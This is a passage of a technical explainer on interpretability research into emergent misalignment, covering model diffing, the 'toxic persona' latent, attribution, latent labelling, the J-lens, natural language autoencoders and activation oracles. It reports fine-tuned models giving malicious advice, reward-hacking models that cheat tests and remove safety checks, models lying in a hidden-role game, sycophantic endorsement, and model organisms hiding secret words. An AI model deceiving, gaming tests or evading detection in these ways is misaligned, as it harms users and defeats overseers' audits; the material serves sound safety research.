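If a behaviour appeared during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), researchers can use model diffing, which compares the model before and after. In the simplest version, they run the same prompts through both models, apply the same SAE to both sets of activations, and rank the latents by how much their activation rose.

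Fine-tuning on bad medical advice also strengthens latents for ordinary medicine. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice with one fine-tuned on sound medical advice, so that changes caused by the medical subject matter cancel out. Barez and colleagues describe a different method, in which researchers fine-tune the SAE in stages, changing the model and the data at different stages so they can tell which of the two altered a latent.

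Researchers can also train a crosscoder on both the original and fine-tuned models, which gives each latent a separate direction in each model. They then compare the lengths of the two directions. If a latent's direction has length 0.9 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the original, the fine-tuned model's share of the total length is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, which suggests that fine-tuning created the latent. A share near 0.5 means that both models use it.

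Some apparent differences come from training the crosscoder. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial data in which researchers knew which features the two models shared. One statistical difference between shared and exclusive latents appeared when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 features but disappeared when it had 4,096 latents for 450 features.

Crosscoders also tend to miss the small, rare changes that narrow fine-tuning makes, for the same reason that an SAE leaves out rare concepts. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a loss term for errors in predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and reserved most of the latents for such differences. They tested this on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, such as a false belief or a secret word. In each, steering with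 the three latents that looked most specific to the fine-tuned model changed the behaviour in question. Ordinary crosscoders did not yield latents with comparable effects. A method that uses the activation differences directly, without a dictionary, did about as well as the new crosscoder.

### The toxic persona latent

The best-known search of this kind looked for the latents responsible for emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI began their search by producing more examples of this effect, as described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025; later published at ICLR 2026).

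The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Some of the obviously wrong answers were cartoonish, such as telling a person never to see a doctor. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and other copies on secure or insecure code.

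To measure misalignment, the researchers gave each model 44 prompts and used GPT-4o to identify responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on any of the sets of wrong answers caused misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. When a user asked for ten quick ways to get money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

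The effect also appeared when the researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers instead of giving it examples to copy. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suggest that training can easily bring out broad misalignment, perhaps because the model already represents it.

For this reason they trained their SAE on the base model of GPT-4o, the version before chat training. The SAE had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active on each token, and took its input from the residual stream at the middle layer. They then narrowed the latents in steps, using the 44 prompts in each one.

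| Criterion | Latents left |
|---|---|
| All latents in the SAE | 2.1 million |
| Largest average rise in activation after fine-tuning on insecure code or obviously wrong answers | 1,000 |
| Most misalignment when added to GPT-4o at one fixed strength | 40 |
| Most misalignment at the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less | 10 |

The researchers ranked the latents by how much their activation rose. The latent with the strongest effect on misalignment ranked 10th, and the final ten also included those ranked 31st, 89th, 340th and 573rd. None of the top nine made the final ten. So the size of the rise was good enough to produce a shortlist of 1,000, but a poor guide to which of those latents mattered most.

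Latent 10 activates on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as two German airmen in the Second World War laughing about the towns they had attacked. In chats, it activates strongly on jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to play a character without rules. Its highest activation in a prompt distinguished these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model answer like a comically evil character. The researchers named latent 10 the toxic persona latent. Six of the other nine latents had some connection to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

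Subtracting the direction of latent 10 made the misaligned models behave better. This almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice, according to OpenAI's research summary *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025).

Another experiment suggests why fine-tuning strengthens this latent. When the researchers added its direction to the original model, the model became better at predicting the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset, and worse at predicting the correct answers in almost all the other datasets. Playing a toxic character makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice rewards the model for playing one. The character also has many other behaviours, which would explain why misalignment spreads to unrelated questions.

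The change in latent 10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this evidence is weakened because the researchers had chosen the latent using the same prompts and many of the same models. Two other results are stronger evidence that latent 10 can give early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect training data, the latent's activation rose with as little as 5% incorrect data, while misalignment became measurable only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. They also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on the tests meant to check them. This model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts, but latent 10 was more active than in a model trained on honest answers. On other tests, the cheating model was more likely to deceive users and remove safety checks.

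The search was easier than a real audit would be because Wang and colleagues already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that triggered it, and could compare models before and after a short period of narrow training. To see how much the prompts had helped, they repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning data. Latent 10 ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd, so an auditor reading descriptions of the top 100 could have found them, but two of the ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000.

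### Latents for a helpful assistant

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some latents. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. The researchers steered the misaligned models with each one to restore its activation. Steering with several of them made the models behave well again, and many of these activated on explanations, practical advice or answers in question-and-answer texts.

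The latent that weakened most also had the strongest effect. Adding its direction brought misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model, while the other helpful latents made the models less coherent. In chat data, it was most active at the marker that opens the assistant's message. The researchers called it the assistant persona latent.

Subtracting the helpful latents from the original GPT-4o had only a limited effect, whereas the toxic persona latent could steer a model both into and out of misalignment. OpenAI concludes that the toxic latents drive misalignment and the helpful ones protect against it. Losing a helpful latent does not seem to be enough to cause misalignment, even when restoring it stops the misalignment. A developer who found only the assistant persona latent could therefore suppress the misalignment without knowing what produced it.

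### Attribution

A change in activation doesn't show that a latent affected the model's answer, and measuring it requires two closely related models. Attribution needs only one model and estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular output:

attribution of latent i = f_i × (∂ log p / ∂f_i)

Here f_i is the latent's activation and p is the probability of the output. The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which log p changes with the activation. A single backward pass, a calculation also used in training, computes the gradients for every latent. Removing the latents one at a time would take two million runs.

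In the two-neuron example, a harmful request of strength 1 appears inside chemistry homework of strength 2. We assume here that the model refuses. The gradients below are invented.

| Latent | Activation | Gradient for the refusal | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Chemistry homework | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Medical text | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Ranking latents by activation would put the chemistry latent first, although it has little influence on the refusal. If we ranked them by gradient, the medical text latent would come first. It could cause a refusal, but it didn't cause this one because the request contains no medical text.

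Guo and colleagues tested how well such estimates predict the effect of removing a latent in four model-SAE pairs. The gradient estimate predicted the right direction of change in 91 to 97% of cases, while a linear probe did so in only 17 to 35%. The probe may have done poorly partly because it used only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that were active only on earlier tokens. On new prompts, removing latents chosen by attribution also had larger effects than removing latents chosen by correlation or probe weights.

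### When attribution misleads

The gradient holds only for tiny changes, while removing a latent can be a large one. Suppose the probability of refusal is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(10f − 4))

where f is the activation of the harmful latent. At f = 1, the model refuses with a probability of 99.75%. Since p can hardly rise any further, the curve is almost flat there and the attribution is only 0.025. But at f = 0 the probability is 1.8%, so removing the latent lowers log p by 4.0, about 160 times the estimate. An investigator could miss the cause of a refusal because the model was so certain to refuse.

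*AtP* (2024) identifies this kind of flat region as one common reason for overlooking important components. Another is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. If a component raises log p by 1 directly but lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, its true effect is 0.05. Overestimating the indirect effect by 5% would reduce the estimated total to 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

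The estimate can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimates for connections inside a model with the measured effects of replacing their activations. The two correlated only weakly (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice as large as the measured effects. These errors matter less when researchers use attribution only to choose what to test next.

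Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a change, rather than to the component itself. They propose a reliability score, which is the estimated bend in the curve divided by the original estimate. A score near zero means the estimate is probably sound, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the refusal example the score is about 5, a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable. Correcting once for the bend raises the estimate only from 0.025 to 0.15, but splitting the removal into five smaller steps and correcting each gives 4.00, which is almost exactly right.

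One paper suggests estimating everything with little compute, flagging the estimates that score badly and correcting only those. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%. The paper leaves SAE latents for later work, and an SAE's cut-offs may add further errors.

### One latent behind two behaviours

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), two members of the team that found the toxic persona latent, later used attribution. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, they explain that their earlier search could have missed the latents that mattered most because it tested only those whose activation had changed a lot.

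Their new method compares two answers that one model gives to the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without. For each answer, they multiply the gradient by how far the activation along the latent's direction is above its usual level, and average this over the prompt's tokens. They subtract the good answer's result from the bad answer's, which removes whatever contributes equally to both, then average the differences over many prompts.

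They applied this to a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on false health information, using 35 pairs of answers. The words most closely matching the directions of the top latents included "outrage" for the first, "murdering" for the second and "fraudulent" for the fourth. They also applied it to a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both cases, they steered with the 100 latents ranked highest by attribution and the 100 ranked highest by difference in activation. More of the attribution latents changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

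The same latent ranked first in both studies. Steering with it also had the largest effect of any latent on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. It responds to heated political argument, and steering with it produced aggressive, extreme language, so the researchers called it the "provocative" latent. They found the overlap surprising and did not explain it. The latent may make answers more extreme in general, which could turn mild agreement into reckless endorsement and a blunt opinion into a malicious one. In that case, it would be useful for controlling both behaviours without representing either.

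### Tracing persona features to training data

If fine-tuning strengthens characters that a model already represents, those characters must come from earlier training. In August 2026, Vetter and colleagues looked for their source. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers. This made 17 to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions misaligned.

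Most of the 200 latents whose activation rose most had no obvious connection to misalignment and instead tracked features such as the structure of a conversation. Using descriptions of the latents, they chose about 30 candidates per model by hand and steered with each. Of 126 candidates, 25 caused misalignment. The strongest, a latent for harmful jailbreak characters in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Again, how much a latent's activation had risen did not predict how well it steered. But latents drawn at random from the same 200 almost never caused misalignment, so the descriptions had helped with the selection.

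The models' training data is not public, so the researchers searched a million web documents from a similar collection for those that most activated 23 of these latents. They found fictional villains, stories of domination and abuse, and mocking or cynical commentary, often from blogs and fan sites. Fine-tuning on a latent's top 1,000 documents raised its activation for 21 of the 23.

The documents themselves did not reliably make the models misaligned. Even when the researchers turned them into question-and-answer pairs, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new pairs based on the same documents, misalignment in Gemma 3 reached 10.4% with less than 10% incoherence. Similar pairs based on random documents gave 4.0% at the same training setting. So the subject of the documents matters, but so does the form of the answers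 or the fact that a model wrote them, two effects the researchers could not separate.

This is indirect evidence about where the features come from. A document that activates a latent did not necessarily help create it, and may not have been in the models' training data. A direct test would require removing such texts before pretraining and checking whether the latent still formed, which was beyond the researchers' budget.

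Testing the data used for fine-tuning is easier. In an experiment on Gemma-2 2B, Shi and colleagues removed the half of a mixed code dataset that was closest to toxic features, which reduced misaligned outputs from 87 to 57. Removing the same number of examples at random helped less, and using a language model to choose them worked about as well as using the features.

### One feature or several

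A search can find a convincing candidate and still miss part of the cause. Suppose two latents both contribute to refusal in the earlier formula, so p depends on 10(f₁ + f₂) − 4, and both have an activation of 1. Removing either one leaves the probability of refusal at 99.75%, but removing both reduces it to 1.8%. Attribution is close to zero for each, and testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

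Something like this may happen with refusal in real models. Joad and colleagues mention an earlier finding that some refusal features stay dormant until the features that come before them are suppressed.

Several latents can also each contribute a different part of a behaviour. In the GPT-4o study, the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while a sarcasm latent led it to give false answers. No single latent produced the same mix of misbehaviours as any of the fine-tuned models.

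The most direct test of redundancy is *BLOCK-EM*, in which Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice, and selected 20 latents that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty whenever one of these latents moved in the harmful direction. Across six kinds of bad advice, this reduced misalignment by an average of 93% on prompts they had not used to choose the latents, and the models still learned to give the bad advice. Penalising latents chosen only because their activation had changed most worked less well, and penalising random ones did nothing.

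With longer training, misalignment gradually returned, even when the researchers froze all the layers after the one with the penalty. Getting around the penalty therefore did not require changes to later layers. Replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's while the model wrote its answers removed the misalignment, which means the signal was still passing through that layer. A new search in that layer found other latents that could steer the behaviour, and penalising these together with the original 20 kept misalignment lower.

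This shows that other latents can take over when the usual ones are blocked and training keeps pushing towards the behaviour, but not that they contributed to it beforehand. Either way, a developer who blocks only the strongest latent may just delay the behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that penalising more latents reduced misalignment more.

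## Working out what a candidate feature represents

A search like the one for the toxic persona latent ends with a handful of numbered latents, and researchers must then work out what each one represents. They can read the texts that activate a latent, or look at which words its direction makes the model more likely to produce. Some also train language models to describe activations in plain English. The answers from all of these methods are readable but can be wrong. For example, labels that mention deception did badly when researchers checked them against a model's actual lies.

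### Labels from activating texts

Most latents get their labels automatically. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model, record the latent's activation on every token, and show a language model the passages where the activation was highest. The language model writes a short label. A second language model then uses the label to predict the latent's activations on new passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, as in the study by Weng and colleagues.

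The result depends heavily on the choice of passages. Suppose a latent responds to stories about liars, and its highest activations come from tales of con men and spies. A language model that sees only those might reasonably label it "deception". The table gives invented activations for six new passages, with the predictions that this label and a more accurate one would produce:

| New passage | Real activation | Predicted from "deception" | Predicted from "stories about liars" |
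|---|---|---|---|
| Novel in which a con man cheats a widow | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Thriller about a double agent | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Novel with a masked ball | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| News report on tax fraud | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Chat in which an AI assistant lies about deleting a file | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Recipe for soup | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the test uses only the passages about the con man, the double agent and the soup, both labels score 0.98. On all six passages, "deception" falls to 0.29 and "stories about liars" scores 0.93. A developer who ran only the three-passage test would think the latent detects lies, although it is inactive when the assistant lies.

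Sampling weaker activations as well as the strongest ones would find the masked ball text, which suggests that even the better label is slightly too narrow. This sampling would still miss the lying assistant text, because the latent is inactive there. Catching a label that is too broad requires collecting texts that fit the label and checking whether the latent activates on them.

The scores also depend on how researchers set up the labelling. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automated scores to these choices. Even a good score doesn't prove that the model has learned the concept, as the tests on untrained transformers showed.

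### Deception labels and actual lies

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether latents with deception labels respond when a model lies. The researchers adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players hide which side they are on. The prompt told the model to play ruthlessly to win, made it the secret leader of the Fascists, and supplied an invented record of the first five rounds. In the sixth round, another player demanded to know its party. The rules forbade lying in speeches, but nobody enforced them. All 38 models lied at least once, though some had only two trials and Grok 3 lied in two of ten.

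The researchers then used SAEs from Gemma Scope to examine Gemma 2's lies. Latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active, and it may simply respond to a game about hidden roles.

Steering did no better. On Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers tried more than 100 latents related to deception, and the model kept lying even when they turned these down as far as the tool allowed. Turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. One explanation is that the deception latents represent deception as a topic, as in the invented example, and a model that falsely says "I am a Liberal" isn't writing about deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues also consider that strategic deception may be spread over many latents, so that no single one controls it.

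They describe their results as preliminary. The model told these lies in a game it was instructed to win, so the labels might work better or worse on a model that deceives its users without such an instruction.

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared its SAE activations when it made the trade with those when it refused. The two groups separated clearly without any labels. They think this suggests that the activations contain useful information that the deception labels miss. But the latents that separated the groups best had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". These latents may distinguish text about carrying out a trade from text about refusing one, which would not help to detect deception elsewhere.

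### Words that a direction promotes

A second way to interpret a direction is to ask what it makes the model say. A model produces its prediction by multiplying the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step early, to the residual stream at a middle layer:

token probabilities = softmax(W · norm(h))

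Here h is the activation, W is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's final normalisation, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. The method assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as in the last one. This is often false in earlier layers, where the logit lens tends to produce unreadable lists.

In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues introduced a correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It first translates the activation into the coordinates of the final layer:

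J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

token probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

The matrix J records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when a number in the middle layer changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these effects over a thousand prompts, and over the current token and all later ones. On a single prompt, a concept might affect the next word only because of how the model is using it there. The average shows what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

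We can compare the logit lens and the J-lens on the harmful direction from the two-neuron example, (0.8, 0.6), if we treat the plane as a tiny residual stream and leave out the normalisation. Suppose the unembedding row for "Sure" is (0.8, 0.6) and the row for "Sorry" is (−0.6, 0.8). The logit lens scores "Sure" at 1 and "Sorry" at 0, which suggests that the direction promotes compliance. Now suppose the later layers rotate the plane by a quarter turn, so that J turns (0.8, 0.6) into (−0.6, 0.8). The J-lens then scores "Sorry" at 1 and "Sure" at 0. The direction actually promotes refusal, and the logit lens gives the wrong result because it doesn't include the rotation.

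Each row of W · J is the J-lens vector for one token. To describe a candidate direction, a researcher takes its dot product with each of these vectors and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results, as *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) does. The paper also approximates a direction using a small number of J-lens vectors, which gives a shorter list of words.

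J-lens vectors have the effects that the calculation predicts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports an experiment that added the J-lens vector for a word to the activations about halfway through each of 19 language models. In 18 of the models, this made the word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92 to 100% of the 300 words tested. In the other model, Qwen3-8B, it worked for only 52% of words halfway through but for 98.7% in a later layer. The predicted effects on all the other words had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured ones.

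The J-lens can also reveal words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done". In a model trained to write malicious code, it included "secretly" and "trick". But the lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mainly show the next token. The basic method covers only concepts that fit in a single token, though *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends it to longer ones.

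A more basic difficulty for safety is that some behaviours have no typical vocabulary. A direction that makes a model state falsehoods might promote different words in every conversation and so show no clear pattern in the average. A direction that promotes "lie" and "betrayal" may only make the model write about liars.

### Natural language autoencoders

Both approaches so far describe one direction at a time, using a short label or a list of words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in a few sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like an SAE, an NLA learns by compressing activations and rebuilding them, but the compressed version is English text.

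An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The researchers prompt the first part, the verbaliser, to describe an activation, and they replace the vector for a placeholder token in the prompt with that activation. The verbaliser then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second part, the reconstructor, receives only this description. It runs the text through the model's early and middle layers, up to the one the activation came from, and converts the result into an estimate of the original activation.

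Before training, the verbaliser writes nonsense when given activations, and the reconstructor can't recover activations from text. So the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and summarise what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

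A reinforcement learning stage then improves both parts together. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to produce the descriptions that led to smaller errors. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point, where it wrote readable English. The reconstructor learns by ordinary training to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

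The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the descriptions give an error of 0.2, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.75. The summaries alone reached an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the NLAs the researchers evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

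An NLA has no fixed dictionary, so its descriptions can combine several features and include details that no single latent captures. The NLA also needs no separate labelling step, but nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which sentence in the description.

An NLA may still help to interpret a particular direction. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) gave a verbaliser the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. The fine-tuned models were Taboo model organisms, which give hints about a secret word but never say it. For most of these models, the verbaliser's descriptions revealed the word.

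NLAs take a lot of compute to train and use. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and the NLA then generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation.

### How accurate the descriptions are

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models in five settings where they knew what information an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three, though some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. That NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests, so an NLA that reconstructs activations better than another model's NLA doesn't necessarily describe them better. These tests can't show that NLAs reveal anything new, because a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all of them.

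The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model was reading, and training did not reduce them. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA output included a false claim that the text mentioned a specific chronicle. Statements about the general theme were more accurate than statements about names or quotations, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read NLA output for repeated themes and distrust the details.

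Removing a true statement from a description damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one. But the difference was too noisy to use for judging whether any particular statement was true. The result also covers only statements about the text, which readers can check directly, unlike a statement that the model suspects it is being tested.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction is the wrong test of whether a description is true, because the description only has to contain enough information to pick out the activation. If the verbaliser always wrote "the user is angry" when the model was processing legal text, the reconstructor could learn to turn that sentence into a legal-text activation with little error.

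Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective does not force the descriptions to be meaningful, and they looked for hidden codes. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so a code based on exact wording is unlikely. This result does not answer Šekrst and Geld's objection, because a paraphrase of "the user is angry" still makes the same claim about the user.

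Editing a description and checking whether the model's output changes to match gives better evidence. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a rabbit, the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. So, at least in this example, the part of the description about the planned rhyme corresponded to something the model used.

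### Activation oracles

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) introduced language models that answer questions about activations. Researchers fine-tune these oracles on activations paired with questions and known answers. To study a Taboo model, which has been fine-tuned to keep a word secret, a researcher gives the oracle the model's activations at the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply and asks, "What is the secret word?" Anthropic notes that this works even though the oracle learned only from the activations of the original model, before the fine-tuning for secrecy.

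The original paper warns that oracles often guess wrong and are poorly calibrated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who also trained oracles, found that rewording a question could change test scores by about ten percentage points. They consider an oracle's mistakes harder to spot than an NLA's because the question suggests an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can answer yes just because that is plausible. An NLA's output is stronger evidence if it mentions Russian unprompted.

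Oracles can also miss a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that did not report certain concepts, although other methods could still recover them.

### Reading the model or guessing from the text

A verbaliser's description of an activation can be true without revealing anything about how the model works. The activation contains a lot of information about the text the model has just read, so the verbaliser could work out roughly what the text was and then answer from its own general knowledge. Researchers call this shortcut text inversion.

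*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) showed that some tests can't rule this out. The researchers examined two earlier methods, Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a language model's prompt without any training, and LIT, which fine-tunes a model to answer questions, much like an activation oracle. The benchmark asked for facts such as a country's currency. As a baseline, the researchers gave the original text and the question, but no activations, to an ordinary copy of the model.

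| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The baseline did at least as well as both methods, so a good score on this benchmark is not evidence that a method uses any information beyond the text.

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the target model on biographies of invented people and left the verbaliser unchanged. When both names and facts were made up, both methods scored zero on every question, although the target model had learned the answers. When realistic facts were shuffled among the people, the verbalisers' answers matched stereotypes about the names better than they matched what the target model had learned. In the reverse experiment, only the verbaliser had learned the biographies, and it still answered 12 to 50% of the questions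 correctly.

The zero scores may be partly because the activations contained little information about the answers. In a related test with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe on the target model's activations got only 18 to 38% right. The experiments also used small models and methods that predate NLAs. Li and colleagues still consider verbalisation promising, but want tests that show where an answer came from.

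Newer tools have a similar problem. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that text inversion explained many of the oracles' apparent successes, and that their other answers were often too vague to be proved wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes an improved version that matched a baseline that had no access to the model's internals when given activations from about 20 tokens, and beat it when given 50. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) make the inversion explicit in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. Their method reconstructs the text from the activation, then has a separate model answer questions about that text, so a user can at least see what the answer is based on.

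Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their NLAs sometimes quote the text but can't reproduce all of it, because the descriptions are shorter than the training passages. Taboo models provide a more direct check for copying, since the secret word never appears in their replies. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to 12 such models, and the descriptions named the word at 14 to 27% of the tokens. The verbaliser can't have copied the word from the reply, although it might have guessed it from the hints.

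### Predicting what a model will do

If a description explains a behaviour, it should help someone predict when the behaviour will change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, when explaining some code, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, which showed that the original names had caused it.

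An automated system found thousands of such behaviours and tested what changed them. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript, a behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Claude could send up to five requests to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE with labelled latents.

None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, access to a tool changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across tools and settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The result was similar for a second target model and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 also adjusted the prompts and settings overnight, but this did not help.

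The tools sometimes provided useful information. In the randomNum case, the NLA output described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. But other outputs missed the cause or were misleading, which cancelled out the gains overall. The outputs usually mentioned the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but the transcript already showed both. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA output gave the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

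This result is unlikely to reflect hostility to the tools, because three of the four researchers helped develop NLAs and the fourth was the lead author of the activation oracle paper. They suggest that the same tools had done well on model organisms because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave a concept in the activations that has no place in the conversation, such as a Taboo model's secret word. An investigator can then look for whatever seems out of place, but nothing stands out when the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt.

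People often defend these tools as a way to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on four cases in which an NLA had correctly suggested the cause of a strange behaviour in Claude. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, each model included the right cause in its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. A language model could therefore often have made the NLA's suggestions without looking at any activations.

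In a blog post about the results, Karvonen and colleagues argue that the tools can still be valuable. Most of the behaviours in their test were simple mistakes or odd choices, while safety auditors look at more complex ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, which the model may represent more distinctly. Auditors also often want to know what a model believed rather than what caused its behaviour, though the researchers concede that the two are hard to separate. For example, a report that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a restriction is reassuring only if readers assume the model would otherwise have respected it. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone has changed the prompt or the activations and seen the behaviour change.

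## Testing whether the feature causes the behaviour

To find out whether a feature causes a behaviour, researchers change the feature while the model runs and see how the output changes. Suppose a feature may make a model refuse harmful requests. If the feature is necessary for refusal, removing it should make refusals rarer. If it is sufficient, adding it should produce refusals. If it is specific to refusal, neither change should affect much else.

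Barez and colleagues give a formula for each test:

necessity = 1 − (score with the feature removed / normal score)

sufficiency = score with only the feature left intact / normal score

specificity = size of the effect on the target behaviour / total size of the effects on the target and control behaviours

The score measures the behaviour, for example as the share of harmful requests the model refuses. If removing a direction lowers that share from 90% to 30%, the direction's necessity is 1 − 30/90, or 0.67. If the removal also lowers the model's performance by 10 percentage points on medical questions and doesn't change it on chemistry questions, the direction's specificity is 60 / (60 + 10 + 0), or 0.86, but a team that didn't test medical questions would report 1.

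The sufficiency formula is stricter than most experiments because it replaces everything except the feature with values from a reference input. Most researchers add the feature to otherwise normal activations, so the rest of the model can still contribute to the behaviour.

### Formulas for removing and adding a feature

Directional ablation removes whatever part of an activation x lies along a direction r of length 1:

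x′ = x − (x · r) r

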